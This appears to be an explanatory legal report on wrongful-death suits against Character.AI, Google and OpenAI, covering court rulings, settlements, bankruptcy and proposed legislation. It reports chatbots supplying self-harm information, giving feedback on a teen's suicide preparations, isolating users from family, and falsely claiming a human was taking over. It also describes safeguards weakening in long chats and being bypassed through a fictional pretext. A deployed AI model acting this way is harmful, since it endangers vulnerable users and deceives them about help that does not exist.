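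Google replied that it had only invested in Character Technologies and sold it services. Conway let Garcia pursue two theories against Google. The first was that Google was like the maker of a faulty component, because it had allegedly contributed technology to the app and helped build it in. The second was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires proof that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing. Conway thought Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA could support an inference that it knew.

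The second theory still needed much more proof, because knowing in 2021 that a prototype carried risks is different from knowing in 2023 that another company's app was defective. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not yet consider evidence of anything Google had done since 2021 to correct the problem.

### The speech defence

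The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, because the characters' messages were speech that users had a right to receive. Courts had dismissed many earlier suits that blamed films, songs or games for a death. If the court had accepted the First Amendment argument, the case would have ended before anyone examined how the app worked.

Conway first accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller argue on behalf of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer, and Conway considered the company's position similar. She added in a footnote that the chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights of its own.

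The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared the characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media, both of which have constitutional protection. Conway answered that a resemblance was not enough, and that the defendants had to explain what the resemblance consisted of. Video games have protection because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. The defendants had not explained, she wrote, "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system that generates a chatbot's text.)

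Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies choose which posts to show. If people write software to remove posts that take a certain view, Barrett reasoned, the software carries out their choice. If they let a language model decide what counts as hateful, it is less clear that any human has chosen to express anything. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation.

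The judge said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. That left the question open, and the defendants could have raised it again with evidence. The Associated Press (2025) accurately reported that she had rejected the argument "at least for now". Tech Justice Law overstates the ruling when it says she concluded that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires.

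The free-speech group FIRE calls the analysis in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* cursory, and the criticism has some merit. Barrett was asking whether a platform expresses itself when its software removes a post, whereas Character Technologies was relying on its users' rights. Conway accepted that the company could rely on those rights, but she looked for a human speaker behind the words without explaining why a reader's right should depend on one. The defendants were partly to blame because they offered her little beyond analogies.

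### A product, up to a point

The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, and that Garcia's claims were about ideas and expression, which product liability law does not cover. Florida requires a "product" for strict liability, and the legal text its courts follow gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair.

Conway found case law supporting both sides. Courts had refused to treat the contents of violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books as products. But a Florida trial court had held that the Lyft app was a product, in a suit brought by someone a Lyft driver had hit. The plaintiff claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver and did not object to any idea the app expressed.

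Garcia's complaint contained both kinds of allegation. The sexual messages and the remarks about suicide were content. Conway treated four other complaints as being about design:

- The app did not confirm users' ages.
- It had no adequate way to report a problem.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.
- The company had programmed the characters to use human mannerisms.

She ruled that Character.AI is a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims so far as they arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

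Under this wording, the app is a product as long as the defect lies in its design. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* describes the ruling correctly, but *Judge* (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's, omits the condition and reports that a chatbot "constitutes a product under Florida law". Saying only that she let the design claims proceed would also be incomplete, because she did call the app a product for the purposes of those claims.

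The line is hard to apply to a machine that produces text. A character's human mannerisms are largely words, such as "Uhm" and the claim to be a real person, yet Conway counted them as design. She also reasoned that the alleged design defects were what made the harmful conversations possible. A plaintiff could make that argument about almost any message a chatbot writes. If the case had gone to trial, she would have had to decide which messages the jury could consider, and for what purpose.

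In Amaurie's last chat, ChatGPT's failure to end the conversation after giving him a crisis number looks like a design flaw, while the harmful information it gave him looks more like expression. OpenAI, which also argues that its chatbot is a service, would want a jury to consider the two separately. Lacey's lawyers would say that ChatGPT gave the information because the safeguard failed, which would make the message evidence of the defect.

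### The remaining claims

Garcia lost only one claim outright.

| Claim | Defendants' objection | Conway's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | They had no special relationship with Sewell, so they owed him no duty | Allowed. Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Negligence per se | The chats were not simulated sexual activity under Florida's child exploitation statute | Allowed. Neither side had properly argued the point |
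| Failure to warn | Garcia did not claim to have monitored Sewell's devices or routinely read warnings | Allowed. She alleged that she would have kept him off the app if she had known the danger |
| Deceptive practices | The alleged deception had not harmed Sewell | Allowed. Characters insisted that they were real, and he allegedly believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Sewell got premium features in return | Allowed. His personal data may have been worth more than the access he received |
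| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Their conduct was not outrageous and was not aimed at Garcia | Dismissed. She was not present, and there was no physical contact |

The negligence ruling may be the most useful to other families. A defendant in Florida normally has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has custody of the person, as a hospital does. Conway accepted that Character Technologies had no such control over Sewell, but held that anyone who creates a foreseeable danger must take precautions against it. Such a negligence claim does not depend on whether the app is a product.

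The warning claim closely resembles the one Lacey could bring as a parent. Garcia's negligence per se claim is less helpful to him because it relied on a law about sexual conduct with children. Conway therefore did not have to consider whether a company can "deliberately" encourage a suicide through its software.

The founders had argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Conway kept them in the case for the time being and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on that point before they could raise the argument again.

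### What the order is worth in California

The order does not bind California courts or other federal trial judges in Florida. Conway applied Florida law to decide what a product is, and the judge in San Francisco has to apply California law. The First Amendment is the same in both states, but California's courts need not follow a lower federal court's reading of it, and Conway left the main First Amendment question undecided. The order does not mention Section 230.

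A San Francisco judge may still find the reasoning in Conway's Florida ruling persuasive. But Conway noted that courts were split on the product question, and her two main examples came from California. In 2023, Judge Kuhl, a state trial judge, found that Facebook was more like a service, while the federal social media ruling treated some functions as products. Only California's appeals courts can settle the state's law, and until they do, OpenAI can cite Kuhl's decision.

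The order matters more as a guide to drafting complaints. A federal motion to dismiss is much like a demurrer in California, and Conway showed that a complaint about a chatbot could survive one if it concentrated on the chatbot's features. The same lawyers took that approach in the complaints they filed against OpenAI less than six months later.

An appeals court's decision would have carried more weight. As FIRE notes, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. That June, the digital rights groups CDT and EFF supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The case ended without an appellate ruling on either speech or product liability.

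### The settlements

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* (2026) reports five cases. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) quotes the Florida filing, which described a "mediated settlement in principle". The Associated Press (2026) reported that the court papers did not disclose the terms and that judges still had to approve them. According to Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026), Garcia's case formally ended in October.

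One of the Colorado suits concerned Juliana Peralta, the daughter of Cynthia Montoya. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that Juliana began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. In the Texas case, two families had sued over children who survived, including a 17-year-old with autism.

The claims were settled before any court decided their merits, so no jury heard Sewell's conversations or expert evidence on whether they caused his death, and Garcia never had to prove what Google knew. The settlements are weak evidence of fault, since companies also settle to avoid legal costs and bad publicity. Lawyers in the OpenAI cases can't use them to estimate what a claim is worth, because the amounts are secret.

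### Changes for minors and the bankruptcy

Until August 2024, app stores rated Character.AI suitable for children aged 12 and over. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, the company announced that it would fully ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Garcia told NBC News that the new policy came "too late".

The ban went further than a warning or a filter because it removed the activity that the families blamed. It depended on the company being able to tell who was under 18, and Garcia had alleged that the lack of any age check was one of the product's defects. Federal courts, like California courts, restrict the use of later repairs as evidence, but if the defendants had disputed that a safer design was possible, she could have cited the ban to show that it was.

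Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

The lawsuits probably did Character.AI less damage than the cost of running its app. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's statement to the court. Between January and August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have been losing money even if no family had sued.

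On 2 December, Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform. The bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's intellectual property. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

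Private lawsuits were still pending when the auction ended. The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, families who sued over past harm will generally have to seek payment from the bankrupt company's estate, not the new owner. The bankruptcy filing automatically halted their suits against the company. Bot Mutiny found no explanation in the early court papers it read of how the company would deal with those suits.

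The estate may have little money for people with injury claims, who normally rank with the other unsecured creditors, behind secured lenders. The two cash payments total about $45 million, which is less than the reported debts even before lawyers' fees, although the buyer may take over some liabilities. Insurance could help. Many bankrupt asbestos manufacturers had to set up trusts to pay later victims, but the sale terms that Character.AI has announced include nothing similar. Google is solvent, so it is the more valuable defendant for any family that can make a case against it, and the halt on lawsuits does not normally protect a co-defendant.

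The sale also affects the chat logs. Character.AI says that it will not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s to the buyer. On 20 November, attorneys general from dozens of states asked the judge for stronger limits that would exclude certain sensitive data, and any models trained on it, from the sale. Jones notes that nobody has established whether the company used Sewell's chats for training. Families who are still suing need the estate to preserve the logs, even if regulators would prefer such data destroyed, because a child's log may be their main evidence.

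### Garcia's testimony and the GUARD Act

Garcia also made the argument about design to Congress. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 September 2025, she objected to a chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). The OpenAI suits make much the same complaint about ChatGPT's Memory feature.

Six weeks later, on 28 October, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act with four colleagues (U.S. Senate, *GUARD Act*, 2025). The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that the bill would also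 require age verification for every chatbot.

The bill closely matches Sewell's case, since he was a child using an app built around simulated relationships. It matches Amaurie's less well, because OpenAI could argue that a general-purpose assistant is not a companion, but the age check and the penalty for encouraging self-harm could still apply. If the bill became law, families in later cases might cite a breach of it as negligence per se, which would be easier than relying on a criminal statute on assisting suicide.

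The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026 as bereaved parents watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a release from the senator's office. Civil liberties and privacy groups object that the bill's language is too broad, The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports. The vote sent the bill to the full Senate, the last step reported so far. To become law, it would still need to pass both chambers and be signed by the president.

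In August another Senate committee approved four bills on children's online safety, some of which cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that they conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless". The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots in 2026. McQue found that technology companies, including Google, were helping to write such laws while seeking exemptions for some of their main products.

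## Raine v. OpenAI: a long chat record and OpenAI's defence

Matthew Raine testified at the same Senate hearing as Garcia. Three weeks earlier, on 26 August 2025, he and his wife, Maria, had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Marquez-Garrett doesn't represent them. Their law firm is Edelson PC, which is based in Chicago and known for privacy suits against technology companies. Tech Justice Law helped prepare the case. The Raines' *Complaint* (2025) lists Meetali Jain and two colleagues alongside Edelson's lawyers, and Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) announced the filing. The organisation then left the case, and the Raines' *First Amended Complaint* lists only Edelson.

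Raine v. OpenAI was the first wrongful death suit against the company, and it shaped the seven suits that followed ten weeks later. The Raines' August complaint lists the same five design features, in the same order, that Marquez-Garrett's side blames for Amaurie Lacey's death. It also includes the same statement that the tragedy was not a glitch. Adam's case has a chat log covering seven months and a detailed answer from OpenAI, while Amaurie's has neither.

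### From homework to confidant

Adam lived in Rancho Santa Margarita, California, and began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked it about geometry, chemistry, Spanish grammar and the rules for teenage drivers. In late autumn he told it he felt lonely and empty, and had felt nothing when his dog and grandmother died. According to his parents, ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more, but did not suggest seeing a mental health professional. In December he told it he found the possibility of suicide calming.

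The Raines allege that from January ChatGPT answered their son's questions about suicide methods, sometimes adding crisis resources. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from a suicide attempt. Late that month he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to leave it. Five days before he died, it offered to help him write a farewell letter. In the early hours of 11 April he sent it a photograph of his preparations, and it replied with practical feedback and an invitation to talk. His mother found his body a few hours later.

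His parents had known little of this. Matthew Raine had thought of ChatGPT as a study aid, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer. The couple then spent ten days reading thousands of messages, The Independent reports.

Because the log covers seven months, Adam's parents can argue that he came to confide in ChatGPT and that it then kept him from confiding in anyone else. If only the last night's messages had survived, OpenAI could say that he had already made up his mind and that ChatGPT happened to be there. The late March exchange is probably the most damaging to OpenAI, because Adam was proposing a step that might have led a parent to intervene.

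### What the lawyers counted

The amended complaint also turns the log into numbers:

- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
- OpenAI's moderation software, which estimates how likely a message is to contain self-harm or other sensitive content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%.
- Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
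- By March 2025 Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and 67% of his conversations included mental health themes.

The complaint presents the word counts as "tracked" by OpenAI's systems in real time, but they more likely come from the family's lawyers, who had access to Adam's account. The lawyers later shared an analysis of the account with the Washington Post, whose article Currier (2025) quotes.

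It matters more where the safety scores came from, which the lawyers do not explain. They attribute at least one score to OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool the company also offers to outside developers. If the lawyers ran Adam's messages through that tool after his death, the scores show what OpenAI's software could detect, but they do not prove that it flagged those messages while he was alive. The complaint also describes a more advanced analysis of whole conversations, but only as a hypothetical that "would have revealed" the warning signs. OpenAI's internal records could establish what its systems did.

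ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide, six times as many as Adam's, are weak evidence that it encouraged him. Chatbots usually write much more than their users, and a reply urging Adam to call a suicide prevention line would add to the total just as a harmful reply would. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that the Post's analysis found 74 warnings against suicide, which neither total in the complaint separates from the rest.

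The rise in flagged messages is better evidence, because the same software scored messages from both periods. Part of that rise reflects heavier use, since Adam's time on ChatGPT grew from less than an hour a day in December to almost four hours in March. Just over half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower, so many may have been ambiguous. But if OpenAI's systems did produce those scores at the time, the company would struggle to explain why 23 messages scoring above 90% led to no intervention beyond ChatGPT's own replies.

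### What the flags show about human knowledge

None of the figures shows that anyone at OpenAI read Adam's messages, and a flag for self-harm probably never reached an employee. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about its safeguards published the day the Raines sued, describes human review only for users who appear to be planning to harm others. OpenAI added that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

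This weakens any suggestion that OpenAI's staff watched Adam deteriorate and did nothing. The family still has a perhaps stronger complaint, that OpenAI built software to measure this danger without arranging for anyone to receive the results. A jury could find that careless even if no employee had heard of Adam. For punitive damages, the Raines would need evidence that senior managers knew nobody received the results and accepted that.

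The complaint says that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's crisis in real time, but the moderation tool gave his last photograph a 0% risk of self-harm, even though ChatGPT's written reply acknowledged what he was asking about. This discrepancy is good evidence of a defect, but it does little to show that the moderation system detected the final danger and let the conversation continue. OpenAI conceded a similar weakness in its August post, which said that some content the company should have blocked got through, usually because its software underestimated the severity.

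The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have stopped conversations about suicide the way it blocks copyright violations, and chose not to. They note that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a whole book and that it once refused to make Adam an image of a public figure. But in these examples ChatGPT refuses a single request, and the user can keep typing. OpenAI also says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. The family would have a stronger argument if it claimed that OpenAI enforced its copyright rule more reliably than its self-harm rule, although the complaint gives only a few examples to support even that.

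### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI also wrote in its August post that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. Plaintiffs quote this admission most. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later gives an answer that breaks its own rules.

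The Raines allege something close to this. Events in Amaurie's last chat followed a similar order, although the chat took place within one afternoon and evening and may not have been what OpenAI meant by a long one.

The lawyers found related evidence in the safety report that OpenAI published with its GPT-5 model on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% on avoiding self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but only 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. These percentages don't measure how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use, since developers tend to fill such tests with difficult cases. But they do suggest that single-question tests could miss failures that appear in longer conversations, and Adam's use consisted largely of long exchanges.

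The family's difficulty is showing when OpenAI learned of the weakness. OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about it, without giving a date. The amended complaint leaves open whether the company found it during the hurried testing of May 2024 or in the months afterwards. If OpenAI knew before April 2025, the failure-to-warn claim becomes much stronger, because no ordinary parent would guess that a safeguard weakens as a child keeps talking. If the company learned of it only that summer, the Raines would have to show that it should have looked sooner. Their lawyers also say that OpenAI admitted the flaw only after the lawsuit had exposed it, but that is hard to establish because the post and the lawsuit appeared on the same day.

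OpenAI has since reported that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of suicide-related responses meeting its standards from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The company put the new model's reliability in longer conversations above 95%. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced changes in May 2026 for cases where the risk emerges gradually.

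These are OpenAI's own measurements, but the Raines could offer the improvements as evidence that a safer design was feasible. They could do so at least for their strict liability claims, because California's rule limiting evidence of later repairs does not apply to strict liability. OpenAI can respond that the techniques did not exist when Adam was using ChatGPT.

### The amended complaint and the loosened rules

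The lawsuit at first mainly accused OpenAI of haste. Jay Edelson, who leads the family's legal team, told Fortune that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to add a more serious accusation, that in the year before Adam died, OpenAI twice deliberately loosened its rules on self-harm to keep people talking.

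They base this on OpenAI's own guidelines for how ChatGPT should behave, which the company has called the Model Spec since May 2024.

| Date | Document | Instruction on self-harm, as the complaint quotes it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Snapshot of ChatGPT Model Behavior Guidelines | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| 8 May 2024 | First Model Spec | Help users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not change or quit the conversation |
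| 12 February 2025 | Revised Model Spec | Try to prevent imminent harm, do not encourage or enable self-harm, and never change or quit the conversation. Self-harm is not on the list of disallowed content |

The family's best evidence is OpenAI's own instruction never to quit the conversation, which directly contradicts what the Raines say a safe product would have done. It also shows that ChatGPT kept talking by design, which the chat log alone cannot establish.

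The complaint exaggerates the earlier rule, however. The lawyers say the 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse "any discussion" of suicide, but the words they quote cover material that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A teenager who writes that he feels suicidal is not necessarily asking for any of those. The complaint is also inconsistent about the 2024 document. One passage says the document told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, and another says it abolished the refusal rule. Both can be true only if refusing to help with self-harm is different from refusing to talk about it. OpenAI will probably say it always kept the rule against helping and relaxed only the rule against talking.

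The company has also given a reason for the change that has nothing to do with profit. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, before the Raines sued, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that users who mention suicide find it jarring if the chatbot cuts them off, so the company trained it to continue while directing them to help. This explanation is reasonable, since a crisis counsellor wouldn't hang up on a caller either, but a counsellor can judge how much danger the caller is in and send someone, and ChatGPT could do neither. In its August post, OpenAI also says its goal "isn't to hold people's attention". To prove the opposite, the Raines will need internal documents in which someone weighed the rule against the time people spent on ChatGPT.

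The February 2025 revision is harder to connect to Adam's death. His parents say that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. But he had been confiding in ChatGPT since the autumn, and a growing attachment could explain the increase without any change in the rules. Also, the complaint itself quotes Altman describing the Model Spec as "how we intend for the model to behave", so publishing a new version on 12 February does not establish that the model Adam used began to act differently that day.

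ChatGPT's worst replies seem to have broken even the loosened rules. The family's lawyers say its offer to help with a farewell letter followed the 2025 guidelines exactly, because it acknowledged his feelings, reassured him and kept him talking. But those guidelines also barred ChatGPT from enabling self-harm or normalising harmful behaviour. The offer can therefore be blamed on a bad rule or on ChatGPT's failure to follow the rule against enabling self-harm. The family could win on either explanation, but only a bad rule would support the accusation that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to behave this way.

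The amendment left the seven claims unchanged. They largely match Lacey's, except that the Raines do not separately claim that OpenAI aided a suicide. The new allegations matter mostly for punitive damages, because a deliberate decision supports them more strongly than a hurried launch does.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, arguing mainly that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Much of the coverage focused on a fallback argument, that he had misused the product. Radio Royal's *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible for teenager's death* quotes the opening words of that argument, "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event". Defendants commonly plead in the alternative like this, and doing so does not commit OpenAI to saying that Adam was to blame.

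#### Misuse and the terms of use

OpenAI's fallback argument is that the harm resulted "in whole or in part" from Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, including unauthorised or unforeseeable use. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* reproduces the passage. OpenAI's terms of use prohibited users from asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, and required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. The company also cited a clause telling users not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information".

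Edelson called the filing "disturbing". He told reporters that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

The family has the stronger argument on this point. Only unforeseeable misuse defeats a strict liability claim, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for two years to respond to people who wanted to hurt themselves. The words "in part" may be more useful to the company, because a jury can reduce damages for the user's share of the fault. It is unclear how much fault a jury would assign to a suicidal 16-year-old.

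The terms of use are weak protection for similar reasons. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs can do so. Since the 1960s, its courts have also refused to let sellers use contracts to avoid strict liability for injuries to consumers. The clause about truth warns users about wrong answers, but the Raines object to replies that were dangerous even if accurate. According to the amended complaint, ChatGPT's Memory had recorded that Adam was 16. His age meant he needed a parent's permission, and the Raines say ChatGPT kept talking to him anyway.

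#### The fictional pretext

OpenAI also says that Adam got past its safeguards by giving ChatGPT a fictional pretext. This is a more serious argument than the one about the terms of use, since it suggests that ChatGPT would have refused if he had been honest about his reasons.

The family replies that ChatGPT suggested the pretext. The Daily Wire's *After Repeatedly Confiding In ChatGPT, Teen Committed Suicide* quotes the New York Times as reporting the same thing. The Raines add that the Model Spec told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and discouraged it from asking users what they meant.

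If the full log confirms that ChatGPT suggested the pretext, this defence is very weak. Even if it doesn't, a pretext does not explain the many messages in which Adam wrote openly about his own feelings and attempts. OpenAI might say that ChatGPT could not always access his earlier conversations in later ones. That could be true, but it would draw attention to what Memory stored and left out.

#### More than 100 referrals to help

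The referrals OpenAI cites in its defence pointed Adam to trusted people as well as crisis resources, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Post's figure of 74 warnings is lower, perhaps because OpenAI also counted suggestions to talk to someone he knew. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT gave roughly one referral for every two times Adam mentioned suicide, compared with about one for every three by the Post's count.

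The Raines do not deny the referrals. The Oman Observer reports that Matthew Raine saw helpline messages "again and again" when he read the log. The Raines argue in their amended complaint that the instruction never to quit the conversation undercut the referrals, because ChatGPT would mention help and then keep talking.

This is OpenAI's best evidence that ChatGPT directed Adam to people who could help him. It also means that ChatGPT's safeguards responded to signs of danger more than 100 times, and that OpenAI had provided for no further step, however many times this happened. The total doesn't show whether the referrals continued into his last days, or how many accompanied information he should never have received. The August complaint describes referrals accompanied by such information in the early months of 2025.

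#### Earlier risk factors

Adam told ChatGPT that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it, Bloomberg Law reports. OpenAI also says that he told the chatbot about increasing his dose of a medication that carries a warning about suicidal thoughts in young people. According to OpenAI's answer, he told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him.

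The family accepts at least the first part. Their amended complaint quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. They use the same history against OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT continued to discuss suicide with him after he had told it how vulnerable he was.

Adam's history does make it harder to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, and a jury would have to hear it. The claim that people ignored him deserves more caution, because it is his own description of his family and friends, written to a chatbot that was allegedly encouraging him to think nobody else understood him. In one exchange the Raines quote, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the version of him that he chose to show. What Adam wrote about other people in those weeks may partly reflect what ChatGPT had been writing to him.

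#### Passages missing from the complaint

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that need more context. The company gave the transcripts to the court under seal, so the public cannot read them.

The Raines' own filings show that the criticism is fair in at least two places. Their opening summary of the December exchange quotes ChatGPT as saying that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an escape, but leaves out the sympathetic sentences that came first, which appear in a longer quotation later in the August complaint. The amended complaint's opening account of the final exchange omits a line that appears about thirty pages later, in which ChatGPT asked Adam to talk "before you lean into anything final". The lawyers present that line as another attempt to keep him engaged, but a reader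 could just as well take it as a clumsy attempt to stop him. Neither passage excuses the practical feedback ChatGPT gave him that night, but both make its replies look more mixed than the summaries do.

The family responded by opening up more of the record. On 17 December OpenAI added a note to its post saying that the Raines had chosen to keep only a select portion of the transcripts under seal and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on the rest. A family that feared the full log would be unlikely to open up more of it. Still, the Post reported the same month that the full conversations were not public, so outsiders could not check either side's selection.

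### Where the case stands

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine suit among the cases in the coordinated proceeding, which the Raines had opposed joining. Judge Murphy's February 2026 suspension therefore also applied to them. On 27 February OpenAI said that the court would name the coordination judge within days and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases. News coverage since then gives no trial date for the Raines and no ruling on OpenAI's misuse or terms-of-use defence.

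## How seven suits became thirty-three: the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco

On 6 November 2025, Marquez-Garrett and their partners filed seven suits against OpenAI, three in San Francisco (Lacey, Enneking and Irwin) and four in Los Angeles (Shamblin, Ceccanti, Madden and Brooks). Eight days later they asked for one judge to take all seven, along with the Raines' suit. The Raines' case stopped three months later because of that request.

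Amaurie Lacey is the only minor among the seven. Fortune (2025) summarised the suits as claiming that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems. The lawyers say Brooks had no such problems. But at least two of the adults who died had been suicidal before they grew close to the chatbot, so OpenAI will ask juries how much of the harm had begun by then.

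### Zane Shamblin's log

Shamblin, the 23-year-old Texas graduate, left the fullest record of the seven. *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, a CNN report by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, draws on nearly 70 pages of his last conversation with ChatGPT and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages. The conversation began just before midnight on 24 July 2025 and lasted more than four and a half hours. Shamblin wrote repeatedly that he was about to end his life, and ChatGPT mostly affirmed what he wrote. It gave him a crisis number only near the end.

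The log is also the best evidence in any of the seven suits that ChatGPT came between a user and his family. In June his parents couldn't reach him and asked the police to check on him. The next day he asked ChatGPT how quickly he should answer their texts, and it told him he didn't owe them a prompt reply. It also approved of his keeping his phone on silent.

Some of ChatGPT's other messages help OpenAI's defence. On 2 June, when Shamblin first hinted at suicidal thoughts, it encouraged him to call a crisis line, though it put the suggestion deep inside a long reply. In July it offered to help him write a short message to his family. On the last night it occasionally told him that he could still change his mind. The Social Media Victims Law Center's (2025) summary of the case mentions none of this, and says that ChatGPT romanticised his despair when it should have urged him to seek help.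 The summary fairly describes most of that night, but a jury will also see the messages it omits.

ChatGPT also told Shamblin twice that a human was taking over the conversation. After the first time, in early July, he asked whether it could really do that, and it admitted that it couldn't and the message appeared automatically. It sent him a similar message minutes before he died. His parents say no such feature appears to exist. This may be their simplest argument about design. People can disagree about how warm a chatbot should be, but nobody benefits from a false promise of human help, and OpenAI could have removed it with very little effort.

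Causation is harder to establish. Shamblin had come close to suicide as a teenager. By Thanksgiving 2024 his parents could see that he was struggling, which they put down to a poor job market. His family dates the change in ChatGPT's manner to the same months. He may have withdrawn because of the chatbot, leaned on it because he was already withdrawing, or both. He left a note saying that he spent more time with AI than with people, which supports his parents' account of how much he used it but doesn't settle which came first.

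The Lanier Law Firm, whose founder won the K.G.M. verdict against Meta and Google, joined only this suit of the seven. It is also the only one to rely on California's manslaughter statute as well as the statute on aiding suicide.

### The five other adults

Joshua Enneking, 26, of Florida, turned to ChatGPT to cope with anxiety, suicidal thoughts and a struggle with his gender identity. According to the lawyers, he asked what would make its human review system report a conversation, and ChatGPT answered that reports were rare and usually required imminent plans with specifics. He then gave it specifics and waited hours for help, but none came. Later that month, OpenAI said publicly that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. If the log confirms the exchange, his mother can argue that ChatGPT misled him about the safeguard he was trying to use.

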